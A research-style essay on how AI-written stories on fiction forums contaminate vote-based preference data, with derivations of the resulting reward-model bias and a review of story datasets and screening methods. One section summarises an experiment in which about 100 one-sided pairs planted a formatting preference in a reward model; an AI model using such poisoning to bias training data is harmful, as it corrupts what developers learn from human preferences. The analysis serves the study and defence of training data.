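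Successful stories may attract more suspicion. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, online readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detector supported the accusations, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. A forum story at the top of a thread gets more readers, including more who are inclined to look for signs of AI. If suspicious readers mostly act on stories that are already doing well, AI-written stories would be under-represented at the very top and do better in the middle. Dated copies of the same threads could be used to test this conjecture.

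Whether readers can vote against a story they suspect is AI-written depends on the site. Archive of Our Own has no downvotes, so they can't lower the total a story has received from unsuspecting fans.

### What else can move the Score

**Posting speed.** Typing an average r/WritingPrompts story of 734 words takes about 18 minutes at 40 words a minute, not counting time to think. A chatbot produces one in under a minute, so its user can post first under almost any prompt. Early replies tend to stay near the top. Posters may be exploiting this, but that is a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly AI-written stories appear.

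Speed can also reveal that a poster used AI, since a polished reply three minutes after the prompt will look odd to anyone who checks the time. Participants in Todasco and Cesare's study who believed that a person had written the 200-word story thought it had taken about 148 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for those who saw Claude's name. The more time people thought a story had taken, the more they enjoyed it, though they may also have assumed that a story they enjoyed must have taken longer.

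In serial fiction, publishing quickly may attract readers more directly. Gupta and colleagues describe a devoted reader of a fan fiction writer who published only every two weeks. The reader pasted each chapter into ChatGPT to generate a version of the next. This is a single anecdote, but an author who posted every day would probably have kept that reader.

Posting more stories doesn't raise the average Score, but it improves the odds of having at least one popular story. If each story has a 5% chance of becoming popular, someone who posts 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will. Writing 20 stories by hand might take months, but with a chatbot it takes an afternoon. There is good evidence that a few heavy users produce much of the AI text in other settings, but no good evidence that they win more votes on story forums. Posting so quickly may also hurt them, since moderators treat it as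 a warning sign.

Once a moderator removes a story, other readers can no longer read it in the thread, so its Score mostly stops changing. A story removed after two hours with a Score of 15 might have reached 150 by the next day. A researcher who kept such stories would underestimate how much readers liked them, while one who dropped them would be left with the AI-written stories that moderators had missed, which are probably better and would have higher Scores on average. Removal may also have raised the figures that La Cava and colleagues found, because moderators had presumably deleted some of the worst machine-written comments. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of removal on either kind of forum.

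Someone who runs a network of accounts to build up karma could use some of them to upvote the others. On a prompt with three stories, five votes in the first ten minutes could put one story above the others before most readers arrive. There is no public count of such votes on a story forum, and no evidence that AI-written stories receive more of them than human-written ones. The people most likely to do this are selling something, and they have less reason to do it on a story forum because fiction is an indirect way to sell.

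### When readers' votes favour AI-written stories

The evidence suggests that an AI-written story has a modest advantage when it is short, most voters read for pleasure, and nothing makes them suspect AI. Careful editing or a model tuned to a particular author's style would increase the advantage. In the Chakrabarty experiment, the median cost of tuning and running such a model was $81 per author. Undetected AI replies on r/WritingPrompts since about 2024 fit these conditions fairly well, but many of the forum's voters are writers, who may judge more like the trained writers in that experiment.

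The advantage probably disappears when a story carries an AI tag or a commenter makes a convincing accusation, and in a community hostile to AI, the story could score much lower than human-written ones. Writers' groups are the clearest case, because their members are more likely to notice machine prose and to dislike it. Early ChatGPT stories may also have received low scores because they were bad, but nobody has tested that on forum votes.

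## How AI-written stories distort preference pairs built from votes

An AI-written story affects training data once a researcher puts it into a preference pair. The size of the effect depends on how many pairs include the story and how often it wins them. Nobody has measured either quantity on a story forum, so the worked examples use invented shares and win rates. Experiments on reward models can test parts of the reasoning, although most of them used chatbot answers instead of stories.

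### Counting the affected pairs

Let $p$ be the share of stories that are AI-written, and suppose a researcher pairs stories at random. The chance that both stories in a pair are human-written is $(1-p)^2$, so the share of pairs with at least one AI-written story is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

If 10% of stories are AI-written, 19% of pairs include at least one. Out of 100 pairs, 81 contain two human-written stories, one contains two AI-written stories, and 18 are mixed pairs, with one of each.

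Forum pairs aren't random, because both stories answer the same prompt. Still, if every story appears in equally many pairs, the share of pairs affected by AI-written stories always lies between $p$ and $2p$, where $p$ is the share of stories that are AI-written. For example, if $p$ is 10%, AI-written stories fill 20 of the 200 places in a hundred pairs. They appear in 20 pairs if each is matched with a human-written story, and in 10 if they are matched only with each other, perhaps because one person posts several replies to the same prompt.

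Stories often appear in different numbers of pairs. In the training set that Fein and colleagues built from r/WritingPrompts, 50,309 stories make up 43,827 pairs, so each story appears in 1.7 pairs on average, and a popular story can appear in many more. If 10% of stories were AI-written and each appeared, on average, in twice as many pairs as a human-written story, they would fill 18% of the places in the pairs, and about 33% of random pairs would include at least one AI-written story.

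A minimum Score can instead lower the share of affected pairs, meaning those with at least one AI-written story. Suppose human-written stories clear the minimum 40% of the time and AI-written ones only 20%. Out of 1,000 stories, 360 of the 900 human-written ones and 20 of the 100 AI-written ones survive. The AI-written share falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the share of affected pairs falls from 19% to about 10%. If AI-written stories were instead one and a half times as likely to pass as human-written ones, their share would rise to 14%, and 27% of pairs would be affected. The evidence on how AI-written stories fare in votes is mixed, so a minimum Score can't be relied on to remove them.

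The AI-written stories that remain after filtering are also the ones readers liked best. A filter that halves the number of AI-written stories may therefore raise the rate at which they win preference pairs, and that rate matters more than the number.

### The bonus for AI style

A reward model isn't told whether a story is AI-written, but it can learn to recognise chatbot prose. Suppose its reward for a story is a bonus $b$ if the story reads as AI-written, plus $s$ for everything else about the story. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. The bonus cancels when both stories are AI-written and is absent when both are human-written, so the model can learn $b$ only from pairs with one human-written and one AI-written story.

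Suppose the AI-written story wins a share $q$ of the mixed pairs, and the two sides are otherwise evenly matched. The average loss on those pairs is

$$-q\log\sigma(b)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-b)$$

Each pair that the AI-written story wins pushes $b$ up by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(b)$, and each pair that it loses pushes $b$ down by an amount proportional to $\sigma(b)$. The pushes balance when $q(1-\sigma(b)) = (1-q)\sigma(b)$, which simplifies to $\sigma(b)=q$. Solving for the bonus gives

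$$b=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The bonus is zero if AI-written stories win 50% of mixed pairs, log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 if they win 60%, and log(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = −0.85 if they win 30%. At 30%, a chatbot-sounding story has to score 0.85 higher than its rival on other qualities for the model to rate the two equally.

The prevalence $p$ does not appear in the formula. A million random pairs include about 2,000 mixed pairs if one story in a thousand is AI-written, and 180,000 if one in ten is. The second dataset updates $b$ ninety times as often, but the updates balance at the same value of $b$. Even rare contamination can therefore teach a definite preference.

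The bonus also has more effect when an engineer uses the model to rank drafts. Readers who favour AI style 60% of the time still choose the other story 40% of the time, but a ranking uses only the order of the rewards. If the model rates two drafts as otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.41 puts the AI-sounding draft first every time.

Whether a positive bonus for AI-written stories is a distortion depends on why they got their votes. If readers upvoted the stories because they enjoyed them, the bonus accurately reflects readers' taste, although a researcher who thinks people wrote all the stories will misread it. If the votes came from early posting or extra accounts, the bonus is wrong. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it uses only which story won each pair.

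The derivation also assumes that the model can distinguish AI style from human writing, which a single trait doesn't allow. Russell and colleagues found that 81% of their AI-written stories and 38% of their human-written ones conveyed emotion mainly through bodily sensation. Suppose a reward model's only input was that trait, 10% of stories were AI-written, AI-written stories won 60% of mixed pairs whether or not they had the trait, and readers were indifferent to the trait itself. The model would then learn a bonus of about 0.06 for bodily sensation instead of 0.41. The bonus is smaller because pairs of human-written stories often differ on the trait too, and in those pairs the trait doesn't affect which story wins. Here $p$ does matter, because it determines how heavily those pairs outweigh the mixed ones.

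A reward model processes the whole text and can combine hundreds of weak signs of AI authorship. Even a word-frequency classifier separated Russell and colleagues' human and AI stories almost perfectly, so stories pasted straight from a chatbot probably receive the full bonus. The bonus will probably be smaller for edited stories. Human authors whose prose resembles a chatbot's will also receive part of the bonus or penalty.

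### Testing the bonus with one-sided pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of rare contamination with a definite preference in *From Lists to Emojis*. They deleted every example containing a list from a large set of paired chatbot answers, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs whose answers differed only in whether they used a list. An unbiased model would prefer the list about half the time.

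| Share of added list pairs | How often the model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so the 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to make a model with no preference for or against lists favour them almost three times out of four. Bold text needed more examples. Adding 0.14% raised the preference for it from 57.5% to 61%, and adding 0.70% raised it to 88%.

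This supports the claim that a small share is enough, but it also shows that the size of the share matters, contrary to the formula. The likely reason is that training stops after a limited number of steps. The added pairs always favoured the list, so $q$ was 1 and the balancing bonus was infinite. No model can reach an infinite bonus, but adding more pairs made the learned bonus larger. In practice, $q$ seems to set the value the bonus moves towards, and $p$ how far it gets during training. The signal in the experiment was also as clear as possible, because the two answers were identical apart from one visible feature. An AI-written story that wins 60% of its pairs on a forum gives a much weaker signal, and a 0.1% share of such stories would probably teach a reward model very little.

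Preference models also exaggerate the milder imbalances in ordinary preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, which the formula turns into a bonus of 0.64. Preference models chose the formatted version 89.5% of the time in pairs where a language model had rewritten an answer to add that formatting. As expected from the argument about ranking, a moderate bonus decides nearly every pair that is otherwise close.

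Exaggeration isn't always an error. The researchers also asked three people to judge each rewritten pair, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the formatting pairs. But they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the technical jargon pairs, even though annotators in the training data had chosen the answer with more jargon just 54.4% of the time, which implies a bonus of only 0.18. Other features of the training data may have contributed, so the disagreement can't be attributed to this small bonus alone.

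A reward model can also favour machine prose before any forum votes enter its training data. *ReMoDetect* (2024), which uses this preference to detect AI text, reports that an existing reward model scored text from chatbots trained on human preferences higher than human-written text. A story reward model built by further training a general one may therefore inherit a preference for AI style. If the finished model favours chatbot stories, that alone doesn't show that the forum's votes were contaminated. It would have to be compared with the model it started from.

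### Random errors do less harm

A forum's AI-written stories may do harm even if they affect only 19% of pairs, although several experiments suggest that wrong labels have little effect on reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models' performance stayed about the same until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random.

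The Bradley–Terry model explains why accuracy is robust to swapped labels and why that robustness is not very reassuring. Suppose readers prefer story A to story B 80% of the time, and a share $e$ of labels is swapped at random. A then wins 80% of the unswapped pairs and 20% of the swapped ones, or $0.8(1-e)+0.2e$ overall. With 10% of labels swapped, A wins 74%, and with 30% swapped, it wins 62%. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 and 0.49 respectively, but A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which story is ahead, so it should barely change even as the gap shrinks sharply.

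Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found this pattern when swapping labels in a set of paired chatbot answers. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. For a small model, the average gap between rewards halved when about 16% of labels were wrong; for a larger one, it took about 33%. In the 80% example, the gap should halve when 22% of labels are wrong, which is between those two figures.

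The swapped labels caused problems that did not show up in accuracy. As Wu swapped more labels, the reward models relied more on length, and the correlation between a text's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. In another test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and a model trained on clean labels judged the choice. Picking helped less as more labels were swapped, and with half of them swapped it was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted models still gave their own choices steadily higher rewards as the number of answers grew, so an engineer watching only those rewards would have thought the selection was working.

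An accuracy test on the reward model can miss damage that shows up in the language model's writing, which may be why *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from the two robustness studies. It examined summaries and dialogue that the language models wrote after training, and found that their quality could be highly sensitive to noisy preferences.

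The effect of swapped labels also depends on which pairs they come from. When Wu swapped 30% of labels, the signal nearly disappeared if they all came from the pairs with the smallest gaps between rewards, but stayed mostly intact if they came from the pairs with the largest gaps. On a forum, the easiest labels to swap are probably those of pairs with close Scores. Five automated votes can reverse a pair with Scores of 40 and 44, but not one with Scores of 40 and 120. Requiring a minimum gap between Scores, such as the 25% that Fein and colleagues used, removes many of the most vulnerable pairs.

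AI-written stories cause something like random error only if they win about half their pairs for reasons unrelated to quality. If they tend to win or tend to lose, the errors go in the same direction and add up to a bonus or penalty. In the list experiment, about 100 one-sided pairs did visible damage, while random swaps had to affect thousands of pairs in a dataset of that size to do the same.

### How the posting-order rule creates a false dislike

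The usual way to correct for the head start of early replies is to keep a pair only if the higher-scored story was posted later. This is sensible for any single pair, but it means the earlier story in every kept pair is the lower-scored one, which biases the data against any kind of story that tends to be posted first. AI-written stories may be one such kind, because chatbots write so quickly.

If the AI-written story in a pair appeared first and won, the rule discards the pair. If it appeared first and lost, the rule keeps the pair. An AI-written story that appeared first can therefore enter the dataset only as "rejected". Suppose readers like both kinds of story equally, so each wins half of the mixed pairs, and the AI-written story appeared first in 80% of them. Out of 100 mixed pairs:

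| Appeared first | Higher Score | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | AI-written | 40 | Discarded |
| AI-written | Human-written | 40 | Kept, AI-written story rejected |
| Human-written | AI-written | 10 | Kept, AI-written story chosen |
| Human-written | Human-written | 10 | Discarded |

The researcher keeps 50 pairs, and the AI-written story wins only 10 of them, or 20%. The reward model therefore learns a bonus of log(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39, for AI style. This is a strong penalty, even though the readers did not dislike AI style.

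The example ignores the advantage of posting early, which is the reason for the rule, but including it doesn't change the result. Suppose the story posted first wins 60% of the time. The researcher then keeps 32 pairs in which the AI-written story came first and lost, and 8 in which it came second and won. The AI-written story wins 8 of these 40 pairs, which is still 20%.

Without the rule, the AI-written stories in this second example would win 56% of the mixed pairs because of their head start, an undeserved bonus of 0.24. With the rule, they get an undeserved penalty of 1.39. When two kinds of story are equally liked, the rule always moves the win rate further from 50% than the head start did, unless the first story to appear wins every time. The rule makes each pair the researcher keeps better evidence, but it makes the collection as a whole worse evidence about any trait correlated with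 speed.

When AI-written stories really are more popular, the rule can hide it. If $f$ is the share of mixed pairs in which the AI-written story came first and $a$ is the share that it would win with no head start for either side, the learned bonus is

$$b=\log\frac{a}{1-a}+\log\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The first term reflects what readers think, and the second comes entirely from the rule. With $f$ at 80%, AI-written stories that readers prefer 60% of the time still get a net penalty of 0.98. Readers would have to prefer them 80% of the time for the two terms to cancel. If AI-written stories came first in only 55% of pairs, the second term would be −0.20. The size of the problem therefore depends on $f$, which nobody has measured.

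The rule may have this kind of side effect among human writers. When Fein and colleagues applied it to r/WritingPrompts, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. Readers may like longer stories, but long stories also take longer to write and so tend to appear later, and under this rule only the later story can win. The researchers corrected the imbalance by removing pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That would not remove a penalty for AI style, because a chatbot can quickly produce a story of any length.

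In principle the AI penalty is easy to correct. A researcher who knows which stories are AI-written can weight each kept pair by the inverse of how common its posting order was before the rule discarded any pairs. In the first example, the 10 pairs that AI-written stories won count as 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50, and the 40 they lost count as 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. This requires the discarded pairs, which published datasets may not include. Researchers who can't identify AI-written stories could check whether a reward model's preferences merely reflect posting time. Spangher and colleagues do something similar for their creative-writing data, testing whether features of the text merely reflect outside circumstances such as the time of day it was posted.

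The documentation for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset is inconsistent about this rule. In its explanation of the rule and its description of the data fields, the preferred comment is the later one, but in its numbered list of selection criteria, it is the earlier one. Following the list would keep only pairs won by the earlier story, and in the first example AI-written stories would win 80% of the mixed pairs instead of 20%.

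### When a reward model only has to spot the machine

Mixed pairs can also harm training by making the task too easy. If the human-written story wins every mixed pair, the reward model can bring its loss on those pairs close to zero by recognising chatbot prose and penalising it very heavily, without learning why one story is better than another.

In preliminary experiments for *StoryAlign*, Xia and colleagues trained reward models directly on pairs of human-written and machine-written stories. The training converged quickly and the models performed worse, which the researchers attributed to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of text. They then made the stories in each pair more alike. For about 30,000 pairs, a language model rewrote a human story with a limited change, for example to its ending, and the original counted as the better version. Another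 10,000 pairs each contained two machine-written continuations, and the better one was taken to be the one whose model had seen the human author's continuation.

The same thing happens outside fiction. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied safety training that adjusts a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When the chosen answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the chatbot itself, the loss dropped to near zero within the first few training steps. These chatbots were easier to trick into harmful answers than chatbots trained on pairs of their own answers. The choice of data made little difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it's unclear how much the safety result applies to judging stories.

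Votes from a real forum should be less extreme. If AI-written stories win 60% of mixed pairs, a model that relies only on recognising AI style can reach an average loss of 0.67 at best, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With a 20% win rate, as in the posting-order example, it can reach 0.50. The shortcut lowers the loss much only when one side nearly always wins, for instance on a forum where suspicious readers downvote anything that sounds like a chatbot. A researcher who keeps only the pairs with the widest gaps in Score could make this worse, because stories that readers downvoted as machine-made would be over-represented among the losers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar collapse in training on the strongest preferences alone, where the loss quickly went to zero and the model learned surface patterns. It also reports that the weakest fifth of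 preferences hurt the model, so keeping only close pairs would not solve the problem either.

It is also hard to say which story a reward model should prefer when one is human-written and the other machine-written. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse on these mixed pairs than on pairs of two machine-written stories, and concluded that the models wrongly favour machine prose. But their test always counts the human-written story as correct. In the experiments on short fiction, general readers chose the AI passage more often than the human one, so some of the supposed errors may match ordinary readers' preferences. Xia and colleagues' own reward model did better on the mixed pairs, which may be because it judges stories better, or partly because the human original always won in 30,000 of its training pairs.

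### Pairs of two AI-written stories

When both stories in a pair are AI-written, the label compares the output of two chatbots or prompts rather than the work of two writers. Such pairs make up 1% of random pairs when 10% of stories are AI-written, but their share grows with the square of the prevalence, to 9% when 30% of stories are AI-written and 25% when half are.

Pairs in which both stories are AI-written don't affect a reward model's bonus for AI style, because the bonus applies to both stories and cancels out. They teach the model to rank machine prose, which may even be useful, because engineers mostly use reward models to choose between machine-written drafts. But the dataset is presented as evidence of what people value in human storytelling, and these pairs show instead which company's chatbot readers preferred in 2024. If one person posted both stories from different accounts,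 the label might show only which account's followers voted.

### Writers who leave

AI-written stories can also change the preference pairs by driving out human writers, and filtering the remaining stories can't undo that. Several writers on Archive of Our Own deleted or hid their work after the accusations of June 2026, but no one has counted how many have left the forums that supply vote data.

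Suppose a forum receives 900 human-written and 100 AI-written stories a month, and the number of human-written stories then falls by a quarter. The AI-written share rises from 10% to 12.9%, and the share of pairs with at least one AI-written story rises from 19% to 24%, even though the number of AI-written stories hasn't changed.

The bonus for AI-written stories depends on which human writers leave. Suppose half of the human-written stories are by strong writers and half are by weaker ones, and AI-written stories win 40% of the time against the strong writers and 80% against the weaker ones. Overall they win 60% and earn a bonus of 0.41. If half of the strong writers leave, two-thirds of the remaining opponents are weak, so AI-written stories win 67% of mixed pairs and the bonus rises to 0.69, even though neither the readers' taste nor the AI-written stories have changed. A model that could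 judge the human stories' quality perfectly would allow for the weaker competition, but no current reward model comes close.

The reward model also cannot detect which writers are missing. Its rewards are only relative, so it rates the best story under a prompt equally highly whether that story beat stories by twenty skilled writers or by two beginners.

### Contaminated test sets and reported accuracy

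Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with the votes on pairs held out of training. Fein and colleagues' best models agreed 78% of the time on 2,480 pairs made from stories posted after 1 January 2023, which could include AI-written ones. Suppose AI-written stories affect a tenth of those pairs, and a model does no better than chance on them. The affected pairs then contribute 5 of its 78 percentage points and the rest contribute 73, so its accuracy on the unaffected pairs is 73 ÷ 90, or 81%. If 19% of the pairs are affected, its accuracy on the rest is 85%.

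A 3-point difference is larger than the uncertainty from the size of the test, which is about 1.6 points either way if the pairs are independent. They aren't quite independent, because some stories appear more than once (3,543 stories fill the test's 4,960 places).

Contamination could equally make a model look better than it is. If the training and test sets share the same distortion, a model that learns it scores higher on the test. In the posting-order example, human-written stories win 80% of the mixed pairs that the rule keeps, so a model that simply rejects anything AI-sounding is right on 80% of those pairs. If those pairs make up a tenth of the test, an overall accuracy of 78% would imply just under 78% on the rest. A model that favours AI prose on a forum where voters punish it might have the same overall accuracy but be right on only 30% of the affected pairs, in which case its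 accuracy on the clean ones would be 83%.

The evidence that the posting-order rule works has the same problem. Fein and colleagues' models reached 70% agreement on the test set when trained with the rule and 65% without it, but the test set was built with the same rule. If the rule favours slowly written stories, a model trained under it would learn that preference and score higher on the test, whether or not it had come any closer to readers' taste.

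The study's best check on this compares the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked drafts, because it relies on crowd-workers rather than votes. The 46 workers preferred the top draft 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. The model had learned something that people outside Reddit also care about, but the margin was modest, even though comparing the best drafts with the worst is about as easy a test as possible. All the drafts came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so the test could not show whether the model scored human and machine writing fairly.

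## Which story datasets are exposed and how they can be screened

The posting date is the first thing to check in a story dataset, because few people could mass-produce stories before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The main collections built on readers' votes or reading figures differ widely on this point:

| Collection | Size | When people posted the stories | Screen for AI-written text |
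|---|---|---|---|
| StoryER (Chen and colleagues) | 116,971 pairs | Before December 2019 | Little need for one |
| LitBench, training (Fein and colleagues) | 43,827 pairs | Before 2023, mostly 2014–2022 | None described |
| LitBench, test (Fein and colleagues) | 2,480 pairs | After 2 January 2023 | None described |
| CreativePreferences, r/WritingPrompts votes (Spangher and colleagues) | 96,080 stories | No range given, but some in or after July 2023 | None described |
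| StoryAlign, reader pairs (Xia and colleagues) | about 6,000 pairs | No dates given | None described |

### LitBench

Fein and colleagues took their training pairs from an existing collection on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The training stories all predate 2023, but they may include some posted in the 32 days after ChatGPT's release. If people posted at a steady rate from 2014 on, about 1% of the 50,309 stories, or roughly 500, date from those days. Most of these were probably human-written.

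The researchers took the test pairs directly from Reddit. They searched the site using the prompts in the 2018 corpus by Fan and colleagues, found more than 5,000 prompts, and discarded every story from before 2023. This avoided overlap with the training pairs and excluded stories that the language models they wanted to test had probably been trained on. But a language model may have written some of the newer stories.

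A 500-word chatbot story with 14 upvotes could pass all of the filters. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens, and then applied the rules on vote gaps, posting order and length. The July 2025 version of the paper describes the test stories as human-written. Its limitations section covers whether upvotes measure quality and the skew of Reddit's users toward male, educated and middle-aged people, but it does not mention AI-written stories. A later version may differ.

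The forum's ban on AI-written stories gives some protection, since moderators have presumably removed some of them. Outsiders can check for any that remain, because the team published the identification numbers of about 3,500 test stories and code that downloads their text from Reddit.

### CreativePreferences

CreativePreferences, collected by Spangher and colleagues, holds 2.8 million texts from seven fields. For its r/WritingPrompts votes, the team took direct replies of at least 200 characters from a Reddit archive and removed bots and exact duplicates, which left about 993,000 stories. They then drew equal numbers of stories with a Score of at least 10 and with a Score below 10, matched for length.

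Their account of this work gives no start or end date for the archive, but one of their example stories answers a prompt from July 2023, so the archive runs at least seven months past ChatGPT's release. The forum had just over a million stories by 2025, so the archive probably covers most of the forum's history, and most of the stories in it should be older than ChatGPT.

The team also found that fragments of links to Reddit communities appeared 10,834 times in the low-scoring stories and 2,126 times in the high-scoring ones. Many low-scoring "stories" were actually a standard moderator notice saying that a submission had been removed. The team deleted 1,957 of these, all from the low-scoring stories. A model trained on the uncorrected data would have partly learned to recognise these notices. On Reddit, "submission" usually means the post that opens a thread, so the notices probably mark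 removed prompts rather than removed stories.

Spangher and colleagues also name two problems they did not fix. Authors' notes about edits are more common in high-scoring stories (1,439 against 866), and the data does not record who wrote each story, so nobody can use an account's history to judge a doubtful one.

When the same team collected new code contributions from GitHub, they favoured those from before 2023 as "contamination control", presumably to limit AI-written code. They mention no such preference when describing the r/WritingPrompts votes.

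CreativePreferences also uses moderators' removals as a label, treating each removal as a judgment of the text. It has 64,788 posts from r/nosleep and three other communities, half of them removed. The removed posts come from a research corpus published in 2018, and the surviving posts date from the same eleven months, so chatbots cannot have written any of them.

The team lists 333,834 comments removed from r/WritingPrompts but has recovered the original text of only 414, and it now runs a program to collect stories before moderators act. Since the forum bans AI, the new removals will probably include AI-written stories. A model trained to predict removal would then learn a mix of what breaks the forum's other rules and what sounds like a chatbot. The removals could be useful as examples of AI-written stories that real people posted, but only if each text comes with the reason it was removed.

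Other fiction in the collection also includes stories from after 2022. Its stories from the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short fiction, date from 2008 to 2025, and the team is still downloading entries to contests on the writing site Reedsy. The contest entries are probably more exposed, because magazine editors had already accepted the Wigleaf stories.

### StoryAlign

StoryAlign's problem with AI-written text is more open, because Xia and colleagues included most of that text on purpose. Of its roughly 100,000 training pairs, only the 6,000 from Douban are based on readers' behaviour. Xia and colleagues describe the measure for these pairs as upvotes in the introduction but as readership counts in the methods section. About 30,000 pairs compare a human story with a model's rewrite of it, and 10,000 compare two machine-written continuations. In the remaining 54,000 or so, models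 wrote both stories, and either another model chose the better one or the larger model's story counted as better. About 94% of the pairs therefore contain machine-written text.

In the 30,000 rewritten pairs, the AI text is always labeled worse because the researchers told the model to damage the original, for example by changing a character's motives, breaking the chain of cause and effect or simplifying the language. They checked the assumption that the human version is better on 20 samples. The label is reasonable for these pairs because the rewrites are worse. But wherever the training data pairs machine prose with human prose, the machine prose is deliberately bad, so a reward model may learn to score machine prose low in general.

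Their earlier reward model, trained directly on human-written and machine-written stories, picked the right story less than 30% of the time on their benchmark. Guessing among the four candidates would give 25%.

Their benchmark is skewed in a similar way. It started with 600 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with one human story and three AI-written ones. Annotators judged only whether the human story was the best of the four, and the researchers dropped the 91 cases in which the annotators were unsure. The other 509 make up 45% of the 1,133 test items. None of them can record a reader preferring an AI-written story, so a model that always rejected AI-written stories would get nearly half the benchmark right.

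Hidden AI-written stories on Douban would matter less. Replacing the 6,000 reader pairs with model-written pairs lowered accuracy only from 75.0% to 73.9%, and raised it on three of the five qualities tested. Replacing the 30,000 rewritten pairs lowered accuracy to 69.9%, though some of that larger drop may reflect the benchmark's bias towards human stories.

### Smaller collections

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) uses 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two pairs of human stories. Each story has 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes, and the two in each pair were posted within 15 minutes of each other. The short interval limits the earlier story's head start without favouring the later one. It therefore avoids the false dislike that the posting-order rule can create. But short stories posted close together are also easy to produce with a chatbot,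 and the paper's dataset section doesn't give dates or describe any screening for AI text.

*Right in the Right Way* uses the 25,000 high-scoring forum stories as examples of human writing. During training, a second model learns to tell them from the story generator's output, and the generator earns a higher reward when its stories pass as human. An AI-written story among the 25,000 would train the second model to classify some AI-written stories as human.

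The forum stories in this project, in StoryAlign and in LitBench's training set all come from collections that one user, euclaise, uploaded to Hugging Face. LitBench dates its stories to before 2023, but the other two papers give no dates. Publishing the date of every story in these uploads would show whether the stories in all three projects predate 2023.

*CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in AI-written stories, screens its human stories, which come from several subreddits, with Binoculars and the commercial detector Copyleaks. According to its limitations section, a small number of the remaining stories may still be AI-written or AI-enhanced. Binoculars did poorly on fiction when Russell and colleagues tested it, so how many remain depends mostly on how well Copyleaks works on forum stories.

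Researchers who commission new stories can monitor the writing process. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recorded typing and attempts to paste text, and asked participants whether they had used AI. It excluded stories by people who said yes and stories that appeared without any typing. It also excluded several off-topic stories about a dragon and a world without pain, because different participants had submitted the same tale, probably from the same source. Someone could still retype a chatbot's story from another screen, but these checks provide much better evidence of human authorship than a forum can.

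### Cutting off at November 2022

The easiest first step in screening is to drop every story posted after November 2022. A cutoff one month earlier would remove about 1% of the stories in LitBench's training set. The cutoff should apply to the date the author posted the story, not the date a researcher copied it.

Authors can revise old work, so the date on a story's page doesn't quite prove that the current text is that old. Serials are the most likely to change, since their authors may rewrite early chapters years later. For Royal Road, Spangher and colleagues used the earliest copy of each opening chapter in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy archived before the cut-off proves that the text existed by then.

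The cut-off misses any change in readers' tastes since then. Evidence from LitBench suggests that this loss is tolerable, at least for the first few years. Its best reward models were trained only on stories posted before 2023 and still agreed with later votes 78% of the time. Their accuracy on held-out pairs from before 2023 is missing. If it were 82%, for example, the four-point drop could come from changed tastes, AI-written stories in the test set, or both.

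Chatbots have probably changed readers' taste. Fan fiction readers now hold certain phrases against a story because they associate them with AI, which readers in 2019 had no reason to do. A reward model trained on old votes may therefore score phrases that today's readers dislike too highly, which is a serious weakness if the model is used to rank a chatbot's drafts.

A cut-off also excludes writers who joined later and makes it impossible to learn how readers vote on AI-written stories. It suits a training set better than a test set, because language models may have read the old stories. This may have little effect on results, however. On five of their tasks, Spangher and colleagues compared texts from before and after December 2023, when the training data of their base model, Llama 3.1, ends. A model trained on the texts themselves beat one limited to explicit criteria by almost the same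 margin in both periods. It would therefore be worth building a second LitBench test set from old stories and reporting results on both sets.

### Removals and account histories

Anyone who needs recent stories has to screen them, which includes dropping posts that moderators have removed and the notices moderators leave behind. Searching for the standard wording catches the notices, as CreativePreferences shows, and a minimum length catches the "[removed]" marker that replaces a deleted text.

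Researchers should check for removals again just before using the data, because moderators may act late. LitBench's test set partly does this by design, since anyone who downloads the stories gets only those Reddit still shows. However, two teams working a year apart will test on slightly different stories, so they cannot compare their results exactly. Some of the missing stories will be human-written, because authors delete their own work and moderators remove stories for breaking other rules.

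The next check is account history. An account that posted similar stories before November 2022 probably belongs to a real writer, although that writer may have started using a chatbot since. Moderators treat rapid posting as a warning sign, but it is not strong enough evidence to exclude anyone by itself.

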